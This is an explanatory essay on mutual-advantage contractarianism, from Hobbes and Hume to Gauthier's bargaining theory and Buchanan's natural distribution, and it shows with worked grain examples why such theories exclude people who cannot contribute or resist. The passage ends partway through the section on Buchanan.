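# Mutual-advantage contractarianism and its exclusion of those who cannot contribute or resist

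## Justice as a bargain among self-interested people

Mutual-advantage contractarianism holds that rules of justice, such as keeping promises and leaving other people's property alone, bind people because each person gains when everyone complies with them. Its defenders start from people who care mainly about their own interests, rather than from the equal worth of persons or the commands of God. They ask which limits such people would accept on their own conduct in return for the same limits on everyone else's. Thomas Hobbes gave the theory its classic form in the seventeenth century, and David Gauthier gave it its most influential modern form in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

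The theory's best-known difficulty concerns people nobody has a selfish reason to bargain with. Philosophers have discussed it mostly in relation to severe disability, animals and future generations, but it arises for anyone whose help others don't need and whose anger they have no reason to fear.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game that shows how people can benefit from accepting a limit. In the story that gives the game its name, two arrested accomplices each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a friendlier version. Bill has a blue cap but would rather have a red one, and Rose has a red cap but would rather have a blue one. Each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 2 and both together at 3. Each must choose whether to hand over their cap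 or keep it.

| | Rose gives her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives his cap** | Bill 2, Rose 2 | Bill 0, Rose 3 |
| **Bill keeps his cap** | Bill 3, Rose 0 | Bill 1, Rose 1 |

If Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 3 by keeping his and only 2 by giving it. If Rose keeps hers, Bill gets 1 by keeping his and nothing by giving it. So Bill does better to keep his cap whatever Rose does, and the same reasoning applies to Rose. Both keep their caps and end with 1 each, although a swap would have left them with 2 each. Both would be better off under a rule requiring them to hand over their caps, even though it would remove an option each wants.

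The *baseline* is what each person has if they reach no agreement, here 1 unit, and each measures any gain from that point. The *cooperative surplus* is what people produce together beyond what they would have without cooperating, here one extra unit each. Whether both gain from the swap depends on the baseline. Suppose Bill is strong enough to seize Rose's cap before they start talking, and does so. If the talks then fail, he has 3 and she has 0. Measured from that baseline, the swap would leave him with 2, one unit worse off. A *no-interaction baseline* is what each would have if the other did not exist. Measured from that baseline, both start at 1 and both still gain from the swap.

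People who agree to swap are still tempted to cheat, since the one who keeps a cap while the other gives still gets 3. A mutual-advantage theorist therefore has to explain why people would keep the rules as well as why they would welcome them. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, lists four conditions that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf places on any theory of this kind. People's interests must partly conflict. Those who contribute must all do better under the rules than they would if nobody complied. Each must expect that if she breaks the rules, the others will stop restraining themselves towards her and leave her worse off than if she had complied. And each must expect the others to comply towards her if she complies.

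As Eriksson notes, writers in this tradition usually also assume that only those who add to the surplus may share in it (the *contribution requirement*). This seems natural enough for neighbouring farmers who help one another with the harvest, an example that goes back to David Hume. Someone who stayed at home while the others worked has a poor claim on the extra grain, but the requirement seems much less natural if that person could not walk.

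### Glaucon and Hobbes

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon gives an early statement of the bargain. He does not believe it himself, but reports what he takes to be a common opinion so that Socrates can refute it. On this view, doing wrong is good for the person who does it and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it exceeds the benefit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and who lack the power to do wrong without also suffering it, agree with one another to do neither. Justice is thus a compromise between the best outcome, wronging others with impunity, and the worst, suffering wrong with no means of revenge. Bill and Rose rank their outcomes in the same way, since each would most like to take without giving and most fears giving without receiving.

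Glaucon adds that a person strong enough to do wrong safely "would be mad" to join such a compact. He illustrates this with the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges the Lydian, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man and an unjust man would behave alike if each had such a ring. This psychological claim is doubtful, since some people presumably would not use the ring. Even so, a person whose only reason to be just is fear of retaliation no longer has that reason once the fear is gone.

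Hobbes's reply, in effect, is that nobody has the ring, because people are close enough in ability for each to be a danger to every other. He makes this argument in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). Even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same threat. This rough equality gives people roughly equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies. Because nobody is safe, striking first is the most reasonable form of defence. Without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in a war of every man against every man, with no farming, trade or building and a constant fear of violent death. Almost any peace improves on that baseline for everybody, and people can use reason to find terms they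 could agree on. To deter cheating, Hobbes proposes a sovereign strong enough to punish it.

Hobbes counts alliances, so his argument does not need each person to be a match for every other. People who are weak individually may be dangerous together. He also treats rough equality as a fact about the world that could have been different. In a later chapter, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, he considers what would follow if one person were far more powerful than the rest. By nature, he claims, everyone had a right to rule everyone else, and people laid that right aside only because none of them could enforce it. A man "of power irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule the others at his own discretion. Hobbes has God in mind, and he rests God's right to rule on omnipotence alone, explicitly setting aside both creation and grace, but nothing in his reasoning limits the conclusion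 to God.

### Hume's weak creatures

Hobbes mentions overwhelming power to explain divine authority. A century later, the Scottish philosopher Hume considered the opposite case, creatures who are overwhelmingly weak. In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argues that justice exists only because it is useful. He does this by imagining changes to the conditions of human life, one at a time. If nature supplied everything anyone could want, nobody would call anything "mine", just as nobody now claims to own the air. If people cared for strangers as much as for themselves, they would need no boundary stones between their fields. At the opposite extreme, the survivors of a shipwreck may seize whatever will save them, and a decent man who falls among bandits may arm himself with any sword within reach, whoever owns it.

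Ordinary life lies between these extremes. Goods are scarce, though labour can increase them, and people favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fairer conduct. The twentieth-century American philosopher John Rawls, following Hume, called such conditions the *circumstances of justice*. Rawls's list also includes a rough equality of power, and Hume had already shown what happens when that condition fails.

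Hume imagines a species of rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker than us in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would not, "properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them", and they could hold no rights or property against us. Our dealings with them would not amount to a society, which requires some degree of equality, but would consist of absolute command on our side and servile obedience on theirs. They would have to give up at once whatever we wanted and would keep their possessions only by our permission, with only our compassion and kindness to restrain us.

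Suppose the creatures have stored grain for the winter and we want it. Taking it from a neighbour would be theft, and the neighbour could demand it back, but on Hume's account the grain does not belong to the creatures, so taking it from them is not theft. Leaving them to starve may still be cruel, and Hume thinks that humanity forbids cruelty. But the creatures have no claim against us, and how much grain they keep depends on our kindness.

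Hume argues that the restraints of justice would be "totally useless" in so unequal a relationship, because no inconvenience ever results from the exercise of a power so secure. The restraints would be useless only to us, since they would be of great use to the creatures, who suffer every inconvenience that our power can cause. Elsewhere in the same section Hume speaks of usefulness to the public at large, which might seem to include everyone, but here he counts only the usefulness of the rules to the people they would restrain. That step makes the passage a piece of mutual-advantage reasoning, and more than two centuries later Brian Barry, the theory's most persistent critic, emphasized it.

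Hume thought the case plainly described the relation of human beings to animals. He also wrote that the superiority of Europeans over the people he called "barbarous Indians" had tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and to throw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". In many nations, he said, men had used their combined physical strength to reduce women to something like slavery. But he thought women could commonly break up this alliance through tact and charm, and so win a share in the rights of society.

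These examples are hard to reconcile with Hume's neat division between justice and gentle usage. The colonists he describes only imagined that the people they faced were helpless, which suggests that those who hold power are poor judges of who lacks it. They also abandoned kindness along with justice, so the protection Hume leaves to the weak failed when they most needed it.

The boundary of justice can also move. Hume describes rules that begin within a single family, extend to several families when these unite, and extend again when separate societies start to trade. The boundary expands as people's dealings with one another become more useful. Hume presents this as progress, but his account would also allow the boundary to contract if those dealings stopped being useful to one side.

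### Two ways of falling outside the bargain

In a remark that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson says that self-interested people have reason to accept moral rules both because others can prey on them and because everyone can benefit from cooperating. A person is therefore worth bargaining with only if they have something to offer or can do some damage. Eriksson accordingly separates two meanings of "vulnerable" in this debate: being unable to add to the stock of resources, and being unable to pose a threat or even an inconvenience to anybody.

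People who produce nothing that others want may still be able to harm them. Imagine a band of men in the hills who have nothing to trade with the villagers below but could easily burn their crops. The villagers have a good selfish reason to make peace with the band, even though it offers only its restraint. Eriksson discusses a milder example, in which two musicians live within earshot of each other and each needs quiet to practise. Each contributes silence at the agreed hours.

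A bedridden engineer may be unable to harm anyone, but if she alone understands the village mill, the villagers will feed her because they need her advice. She can refuse to give it, so she has *leverage*, the power to withhold something another party needs or to harm that party.

Being useful gives people much less bargaining power if they cannot withhold what they provide. Armed overseers who can force labourers to work do not need their agreement, however much grain the labourers produce. Hume's creatures are in the same position. He never describes them as useless, and he assumes that they obey us and own things we might want. They fall outside justice because we can take whatever they have to offer without their agreement.

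Last, imagine a man with advanced dementia and no family, who needs constant care, produces nothing and threatens nobody. The theory has the harshest consequences for people like him. Some people with severe disabilities are in much the same situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that disabled people are not well placed to threaten a society with disruption, so a contractarian's reason for including them would have to be the benefits they are likely to bring.

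Gauthier accepts that those who cannot contribute have no place in the agreement. Few people can contribute nothing at all. Eriksson defines the vulnerable more exactly as those who add less to the surplus than they must take from it to survive. Exclusion then depends on the balance between what a person contributes and what they need, which can change even if the person does not. A cheaper wheelchair or a new kind of job may bring someone into the bargain, and a rise in the cost of care may put the same person outside it.

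### Contractarians and contractualists

Not every social contract theory has this result. Philosophers now usually distinguish two families. Contractarians, who descend from Hobbes, ask what self-interested people would agree to, given what each can gain or lose. Contractualists, who descend from Rousseau and Kant, ask what people could justify to one another as equals. The best-known contractualist is T. M. Scanlon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* summarises his view that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Both contractarians and contractualists want to be able to justify themselves to others, the former as a strategy for winning cooperation and the latter for its own sake.

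The two families treat Hume's creatures differently. On Scanlon's test, the creatures could reasonably reject a principle that let us take their winter grain, because they are rational, and their weakness would make no difference. Contractualists still have a problem with those who cannot reason or make agreements at all, such as infants and people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, argues that any appeal to agreement leads to some form of exclusion. Cook uses "contractarianism" for both families, though the word more commonly refers only to mutual-advantage theory.

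### Outside justice and outside morality

A philosopher can deny that we owe someone duties of justice and still hold that morality limits how we may treat that person. Hume thinks that humanity binds us where justice does not. Eriksson reports that the contemporary economist Robert Sugden similarly accepts that we have duties to help the vulnerable but denies that they are duties of justice. Cook also points out that those who can make an agreement may be a smaller group than those for whom we have moral concern.

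Hobbes leaves the weak with much less. In his state of war nothing can be unjust, and the notions of right and wrong have no place either.

The protection left for people excluded from the bargain therefore depends on how much of morality a theorist tries to derive from it. A theorist who derives only justice from the bargain can still find a duty of kindness elsewhere. But if every moral rule is the product of agreement, the theorist can describe kindness to the excluded only as something that some people happen to want. Contractarians do not deny that people feel sympathy, but they usually leave it out of the argument to show that even people without it would have reason to be moral. Having left it out, they cannot rely on it to protect the weak without drawing on a source of moral reasons other than mutual advantage.

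Critics raise the *vulnerability objection* that a theory of justice cannot be adequate if it denies the benefits of justice to the most vulnerable. Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on why it is wrong to let a disabled person go hungry in a society that has plenty. Hume and Sugden can condemn this as firmly as anyone if it is a failure of kindness, but if it is an injustice, they have misdescribed it. The misdescription has practical consequences, because a person with a claim of justice can demand food and others may enforce the demand, whereas a person who depends on kindness can only keep asking for as long as the need lasts.

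## Gauthier's bargaining theory and why it gives non-contributors nothing

David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher, worked for almost twenty years on the theory he published in *Morals by Agreement*. He wanted to show that morality could be "generated as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice", a phrase the political philosopher Margaret Moore quotes to describe his central aim. His premises are that people have preferences, that they try to satisfy them as fully as they can, and that they can often do better together than apart. He does not assume that people have equal worth, that anyone values fairness, or that anything is good except in relation to what somebody prefers. Gauthier explains in *Morals by Agreement* that economists identify rationality with getting as much of what one wants as possible, which makes any constraint on doing so look irrational.

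Like most contractarians, Gauthier also assumes that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Susan Dimock defends this assumption because people who feel affection for those they bargain with are open to exploitation. She argues that women would suffer most, because most cultures train them from childhood to put other people's welfare first.

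Gauthier's bargainers know who they are. Talented people bargain knowing what they can offer, and everyone knows who has nothing to offer. Rawls, by contrast, has people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own talents and place in society from them. Gauthier (1983) points out in *The Incompleat Egoist* that such people have nothing to bargain about. Nobody can tell her own interests from anyone else's, so one person could choose for all of them.

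Gauthier's project is appealing because a sceptic has to accept so little. Most attempts to refute the egoist start from something the egoist denies. Plato thought that the egoist mistakes his true interests, and Kant thought that reason requires certain conduct of people whatever they want. Gauthier accepts the egoist's views of value and reason, and tries to show that the egoist should give up egoism anyway. If he succeeds, the authority of morality is no more mysterious than that of prudence.

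Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, reports other attractions Sugden sees in contractarianism generally. People who disagree about how to live can still cooperate, and a theorist can justify the rules to each of them in terms that person accepts. The approach also limits what society can demand of any individual. But this also restricts what society may provide for others.

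### Why keep an agreement when cheating pays

Bill and Rose would both gain by swapping caps, but each would gain more by cheating. Hobbes imagined a "Fool" who reasons this way and breaks his covenants whenever he would benefit. Hobbes relied on a sovereign to deter such people. Gauthier wanted people to restrain themselves without one, since punishment is expensive and doesn't deter people when nobody is watching.

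He borrows an example from the political scientist Russell Hardin to show how much people lose if they cannot restrain themselves. Ten people can each pay $5 for a unit of some shared good, such as street lighting, and each unit is worth $1 to every one of them. If they all pay, each receives $10 of benefit for $5. But a person who doesn't pay saves $5 and loses only the $1 her own unit would have brought her, so she is $4 better off whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, nobody pays and they get no lighting.

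Gauthier calls a person who always tries to get the most she can from the situation she faces a *straightforward maximizer*. A *constrained maximizer* keeps to a fair arrangement as long as she expects the others to keep to it and she benefits when everyone does. If either condition fails, she behaves exactly like a straightforward maximizer. She has no general wish to be good, and she will not let others exploit her.

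Gauthier's argument for becoming a constrained maximizer is that the way people choose affects the opportunities they get. Suppose first that everyone can read everyone else's disposition perfectly. Two constrained maximizers who meet will swap caps and end with 2 each. A straightforward maximizer ends with 1 whoever he meets, because nobody will hand a cap to someone who will plainly keep both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) presents this as a choice between dispositions, in which the constrained maximizer always does at least as well as the straightforward one and sometimes better. The argument does not rely on reputation, and Gauthier holds that it would apply even to someone who knew she would face only one such choice in her life.

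Gauthier thinks that real people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but with some mistakes. If people could not read one another at all, the best policy would be to look trustworthy and cheat, as if everyone had Gyges's ring. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) remarked that it would be best of all to appear trustworthy while being out for oneself. Parfit reports Gauthier's reply that people are too translucent to keep up the deception reliably.

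How translucent they need to be depends on the payoffs and on the company they keep. Take the payoffs from the cap example and divide them by three. Cheating someone who cooperates is then worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual refusal 1/3, and cooperating with a cheat 0. The calculation needs three more quantities:

- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
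- *q* is the chance that, when a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she trusts him and he sees that he can cheat her.

In every other case both refuse and get 1/3, which serves as the starting point for everyone. A constrained maximizer meets another of her kind with probability *r* and cooperates successfully with probability *p*, which adds 1/3. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r* and falls for him with probability *q*, which costs her the 1/3 she started with. A straightforward maximizer can gain only by meeting a constrained one and cheating her, which adds 2/3. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

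Constrained maximizer: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

Straightforward maximizer: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximizer does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, which simplifies to *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*

If half the population are constrained maximizers, the chance of successful cooperation must be more than three times the chance of falling for a cheat. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, it must be more than eleven times as great. Even if almost everyone is one, it must be more than twice as great, because a cheat who can pass for a constrained maximizer does very well among people who trust him. The disposition is therefore a good choice among trustworthy people, but a poor one for the first few people who adopt it among egoists.

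Critics doubt that people can recognise one another's dispositions well enough. Gauthier accepts that this is an empirical matter, but answers that people who stand to gain from cooperation have good reason to get better at reading others' dispositions and showing their own. That seems right for neighbours who deal with one another for years, but less convincing for strangers or for anyone able to manage the impression he gives.

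If people are translucent enough, they benefit from becoming constrained maximizers, but it may still not be rational for them to act as constrained maximizers when the time comes. Once Rose has correctly judged Bill to be sincere and given him her cap, it is unclear why he should give her his. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises Gauthier's answer: it is rational to acquire the disposition because of the gains it makes available, and once a person has acquired it, it is rational to act on it towards others who share it.

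Many critics accept the first step and reject the second. Nuclear deterrence, to which Gauthier applied his own argument, shows why. A government that is firmly disposed to answer a nuclear attack in kind may prevent one. But if an attack comes anyway, retaliation will kill millions of people and save nobody. The earlier advantage of having the disposition then seems a very poor reason to act on it.

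In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier defends his theory by arguing that reason assesses dispositions first, and that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to have. In later essays he went further, rejecting the orthodox theory of rational choice. *Rational Deliberation*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his selected papers, describes his view that staying silent is itself the rational choice in the prisoner's dilemma. On this view, rational people choose their parts in an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The act is then rational in itself, as well as the disposition behind it, but a committed egoist will ask why he should accept the new theory of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, Gauthier's critics remain unpersuaded, and revising the theory of rational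 choice has been the least influential way of reconciling morality with self-interest.

### Dividing the gains

Bill and Rose have only one sensible way to cooperate. Most people have many, and different ways favour different parties. Constrained maximizers commit to keeping only fair agreements, so Gauthier needs an account of fair terms that does not rely on a moral idea of fairness. He takes fair terms to be those that rational bargainers would accept.

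Imagine two farmers, Agnes and Bert. Alone, Agnes grows 10 sacks of grain and Bert grows 4. Together they grow 20, which is 6 more than the 14 they would grow separately. The baseline is what each grows alone. Here it is also the no-interaction baseline, since neither farmer affects the other until they agree to work together.

Each begins by claiming as much as possible. Agnes cannot expect Bert to accept less than the 4 sacks he can grow without her, so the most she can claim is her own 10 sacks and the whole surplus of 6, or 16 in all. Bert claims 4 plus 6, or 10. The two claims add up to 26, and there are only 20 sacks, so someone has to give way. Gauthier measures how far each gives way as a proportion of what that person stood to gain:

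relative concession = (claim − payoff) / (claim − baseline)

A person who gets everything she claimed has a relative concession of 0, and a person who gets only the baseline has a relative concession of 1. Under *minimax relative concession*, the parties should choose the division that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

| Agnes receives | Bert receives | Agnes's relative concession | Bert's relative concession | Larger of the two |
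|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 6 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 13 | 7 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 12 | 8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Under the rule, Agnes gets 13 sacks and Bert gets 7. If Agnes insisted on 14, Bert would have to concede two-thirds of what he could have gained, while she would concede only one-third of what she could have gained. Gauthier thinks Bert would refuse, because nobody can expect another rational person to accept worse terms than she would accept herself.

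Gauthier uses a ratio because he does not think one person's satisfaction can be measured against another's. In the 1983 lectures he compares measures of value to temperature scales, whose zero point and unit are arbitrary. The ratio is the same on any such scale. If Bert counts his grain in half-sacks, his claim is 20, his payoff is 14 and his baseline is 8, but his relative concession is still one-half. The parties can therefore compare their concessions without asking whether a sack of grain means more to Bert, who is poorer.

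It very likely does mean more to him, but the rule divides only what cooperation adds, so Agnes still ends up with nearly twice as much grain. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If Agnes had her 10 sacks only because she had raided Bert's field, the rule would still count them as hers before dividing the gains. Gauthier tries to prevent this with the *Lockean proviso*, his ban on bettering one's own position by worsening another's.

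Gauthier later restated the rule in terms of what each party gains. A person's proportionate gain is (payoff − baseline) / (claim − baseline), which for Agnes is (13 − 10) / (16 − 10), or one-half. The restated rule, which he called *maximin proportionate gain*, is to make the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. It is equivalent to the earlier rule because a person's relative concession and proportionate gain always add to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, with two parties the rule matches a solution that the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky formalized in 1975, but the two can differ when there are three or more parties.

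Economists more often use a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, which selects the division with the largest product of the parties' gains. For Agnes and Bert, it gives the same answer as Gauthier's, since 3 × 3 is the largest possible product. The rules diverge when one side would be hurt more if the talks broke down. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite presented a case in 1954 in which Luke and Matthew compete for shares of a limited resource, and open conflict is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. Nash's rule gives Matthew 13/14 of the resource and Luke 1/14. With the same payoffs, Gauthier's rule gives Matthew 7/11 and Luke 4/11, and each gets about 68 per cent of his largest possible gain.

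Under Gauthier's rule, unlike Nash's, a person never does worse because new outcomes that favour her have become possible. Nash's rule has the advantage that if some of the parties pool their shares and apply the rule again among themselves, none of them ends up worse off, which Gauthier's rule cannot guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that no solution is clearly best, and that choosing one means accepting a set of normative judgments. This is awkward for Gauthier, who promised to use only non-moral premises.

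The American philosopher Brian Skyrms studied the division problem by simulating the evolution of populations whose members meet in pairs and each demand a third, a half or two-thirds of some good. If their demands add up to more than the whole, both get nothing. Strategies that do well become more common. In 62 per cent of 10,000 runs from random starting points, the population ended up with everyone demanding half. In the encyclopedia's repeat of the exercise, which added a modest tendency for members to meet others with the same strategy, every plotted run ended that way. These results may help to explain why an equal split of the gains seems natural to so many people, but they do not show that it is rational for each person to accept one.

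Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier has brought morality in earlier, by assuming that the bargainers all seek mutual advantage and are all willing to make concessions. This in effect gives them equal bargaining power, so the impartial result follows automatically. Gauthier has a fair answer in the case of Agnes and Bert. Neither can produce any of the 6 extra sacks without the other, so they are equals in that respect, whatever each can grow alone. Skyrms's pairs are equals in a similar way, since each member can leave the other with nothing by demanding too much. But the answer does not apply to a person whom the others can do without.

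### A person who adds nothing

Now suppose that Dora lives nearby. She grows nothing alone and adds nothing to any group she joins. She and Agnes still produce 10 sacks, she and Bert still produce 4, and all three together still produce 20.

Gauthier allows each person to claim only the surplus that person helps to produce. Dora helps to produce none, so the most she can claim is her baseline of 0. Her relative concession would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. She has nothing to concede and nobody needs a concession from her, so she is not a party to the bargain. Agnes and Bert divide the grain 13 and 7 as before.

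Gauthier has an independent reason for limiting claims. Suppose Dora could claim the whole surplus, as the others do. Three people would each claim 6 sacks, concede two-thirds of that claim, and gain 2. Agnes would have 12 sacks, Bert 6 and Dora 2. Agnes and Bert would each get one sack less than under an agreement without her, and nothing stops them from making one. If they are rational, they will not accept Dora's claim, because the surplus is the same whether or not she joins.

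Nash's rule would not help Dora. If an agreement needed all three signatures, both Nash's rule and Gauthier's would give each person a gain of 2 sacks. If it needs only two, Dora gets nothing under either rule. She is excluded because the others are free to deal without her, so the long dispute over which formula bargainers should use has little bearing on her exclusion.

So far Dora has taken nothing from the others. Suppose now that she needs 3 sacks to live. If Agnes and Bert admit her and give her 3 sacks, they have 17 left, which is 3 more than they would grow working separately. Splitting those extra 3 sacks equally leaves Agnes with 11.5 and Bert with 5.5.

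| | No cooperation | Agnes and Bert agree without Dora | All three agree, and Dora receives what she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agnes** | 10 | 13 | 11.5 |
| **Bert** | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| **Dora** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Agnes and Bert each get 1.5 sacks less if they admit Dora than if they leave her out, but all three still get more than they would with no cooperation at all. An arrangement that feeds Dora is therefore to everyone's advantage if the baseline is what each would have alone. It fails only because Agnes and Bert have a better option. The idea that everyone must gain from the rules is not enough to exclude her. A mutual-advantage theorist also needs the contribution requirement, or some other reason for letting Agnes and Bert compare the agreement with one they could make without her.

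Very small contributors fare better than Dora. Suppose that Clara, who also grows nothing alone, would raise the total from 20 sacks to 21, after deducting the sacks that go to her support. On a natural reading of Gauthier's limit, she can claim 1 sack, while Agnes and Bert can each claim the whole surplus, now 7. Equal relative concessions give each of the three 7/15 of what they claimed from the surplus. Clara gets a little under half a sack on top of her support, and Agnes and Bert each get about a quarter of a sack more than they did without her. Clara's share would shrink if her contribution did. Dora gets nothing because she contributes nothing, and if she needs support, her net contribution is negative.

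Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements also excludes Dora. Agnes has reason to be trustworthy towards Bert because he would otherwise refuse to work with her, and she would lose 3 sacks. If Dora refuses to deal with her, Agnes loses nothing. Being trustworthy towards Dora gives Agnes no new opportunities, so even if Dora somehow obtained a promise of grain, a constrained maximizer would have no reason of Gauthier's kind to honour it.

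Dora has nothing that would give the others a reason to want her agreement, though she may be perfectly able to understand and sign a contract. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, warns against the common assumption that contractarians must exclude animals, infants and people with severe mental disabilities because they cannot consent. Modern contractarians such as Gauthier have in mind a purely hypothetical agreement, so nobody has to sign anything.

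### Whom Gauthier leaves out

Gauthier stated this conclusion himself. On page 268 of *Morals by Agreement*, he placed animals, the unborn and people disabled from birth "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". In an earlier footnote, he distinguished the elderly from the disabled because the elderly have already earned their care through past work.

The philosopher Peter Vallentyne calls this position a "hard line". In a passage that Van Schoelandt (2022) quotes in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, he explains that animals, children, the severely disabled and future generations are not parties to the agreement because they offer able-bodied adults now living no benefit "beyond what the latter can obtain unilaterally".

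That last phrase widens the group considerably. It also covers a plough horse, which, like Hume's creatures, is useful but cannot withhold its work. Vallentyne also names children. Gauthier's sentence does not mention them, and most of them will grow up to contribute. Gauthier has a partial answer for future generations, which relies on each generation overlapping with the next.

People who are temporarily unable to contribute are in a much stronger position than Dora. Nobody contributes while asleep, but Van Schoelandt argues that a mutual-advantage theorist can readily explain why sleepers keep the protection of justice. He also argues that people can prepare for illness and old age by buying insurance or saving while they are working. Since justice includes keeping contracts, the insurer must pay when they fall ill. This doesn't help a person disabled from birth, who never had the chance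 to buy insurance.

### The case for accepting the result

Gauthier's position has a serious defence. Suppose Agnes cares nothing for Dora. Telling her that Dora matters as much as she does will not persuade her to give up 1.5 sacks of grain, because she does not accept that claim. A philosopher who wants morality to bind people whatever they care about has to find a reason that would move Agnes without first changing what she cares about. Gauthier found such a reason for her to deal fairly with Bert, but he looked for one for her to support Dora and concluded that there was none. A critic who dislikes this conclusion must either supply one or admit that morality binds only people who already care about others.

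A defender can add that Dora's grain has to come from somebody. In the example, Bert gives up as much as Agnes, although he has about half as much, and he loses half of what he gained from cooperation. Moral demands for self-sacrifice have often fallen on people who were poorly placed to refuse them, as Dimock's point about women suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jean Hampton, one of Gauthier's sharpest critics, thought contractarians were right to require that moral rules appeal to each individual's self-interest, as a limit on self-sacrifice and exploitation. Gauthier also permits generosity, so Agnes may give Dora grain from her 13 sacks if she wants to, and so may anyone who loves Dora.

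Gauthier replies to readers who still find the conclusion repugnant that repugnance is not an argument. He recommends "trusting theory rather than intuition" on the page after his remark about the disabled, and asks what weight a moral intuition can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. He had already suggested in the 1983 lectures that traditional morality might be no more than "a ragbag of views" with no single rationale. Some moral convictions that people once held confidently were prejudices, so he is entitled to ask for more than a strong feeling.

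But this reply works only if Gauthier's theory is sound. It is in doubt whether acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, and whether there is only one rational way to divide a surplus. Uzan-Milofsky records that Gauthier had abandoned several key points of the book by 1993, though he never gave up the contractarian project. He revised the theory again in 2013. Most people are surer that a society with plenty of food owes some of it to Dora than of any premise in the derivation, so they can reasonably take the conclusion that she is owed nothing as evidence that something in the derivation is wrong.

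The defence also justifies more than its supporters may want. It is most persuasive when the question is whether Agnes must give something up to help Dora. But suppose Dora owns a warm coat that Agnes wants, and Dora cannot stop her from taking it. Agnes gains nothing from a rule that protects Dora's coat, just as she gains nothing from a rule that feeds Dora. If the lack of mutual advantage shows that Agnes owes Dora no grain, it also shows that she may take the coat, unless something other than the agreement protects what Dora already has.

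## Whether the bargain may start from force

The baseline for bargaining determines whether a mutual-advantage theorist can forbid Agnes to take Dora's coat. If people may take whatever they are strong enough to take, the strong enter any later negotiation already holding those things. The American economist James Buchanan thought that people bargain from the positions force has left them in. Gauthier thought that nobody has reason to keep an agreement reached in that way.

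### Buchanan's natural distribution

In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan wanted to explain how law and property could arise among self-interested people without assuming that they were ever equals, since a theory that relies on equality fails if people turn out to be unequal. In the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, he begins with two people on separate islands, each living on what he can produce, and then puts them on the same island. Each can now get food by stealing the other's, but he also has to share the island's resources and spend time hiding and guarding his own food.

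In Buchanan's example, A and B at first leave each other alone. A puts in six units of effort and gets ten units of bananas, while B puts in five and gets twelve. This peace doesn't last, because each can do better by raiding the other's store. They adjust how much they farm, guard and steal until neither can gain by changing his own behaviour. Buchanan calls the result the *natural distribution*, a term he takes from Winston Bush. Each now knows roughly what he will end up with, but nobody yet has a right to anything. Buchanan thinks that people have no basis for making contracts until they have reached this distribution.

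Their first contract is an agreement to disarm. Each agrees to give up some of his guarding and stealing if the other does the same, and both put the effort they save into producing food. Neither has to accept that the other is entitled to what he has.

Sometimes one party will want more than disarmament. Suppose A could grow 12 sacks of grain if B left him alone, and B could grow only 3. But B is a good thief, and when he raids A he ends up with 5 sacks and A with 8. B would lose 2 sacks by agreeing to live on what he grows, so he refuses. If A first hands over 3 sacks, B will have 6 and A will have 9, and both are better off than when B was stealing. Buchanan concludes that people may have to redistribute some goods before they can all accept a system of property. B gets his 3 sacks because he can steal, and a farmer who was equally poor but too weak to steal would be given nothing.

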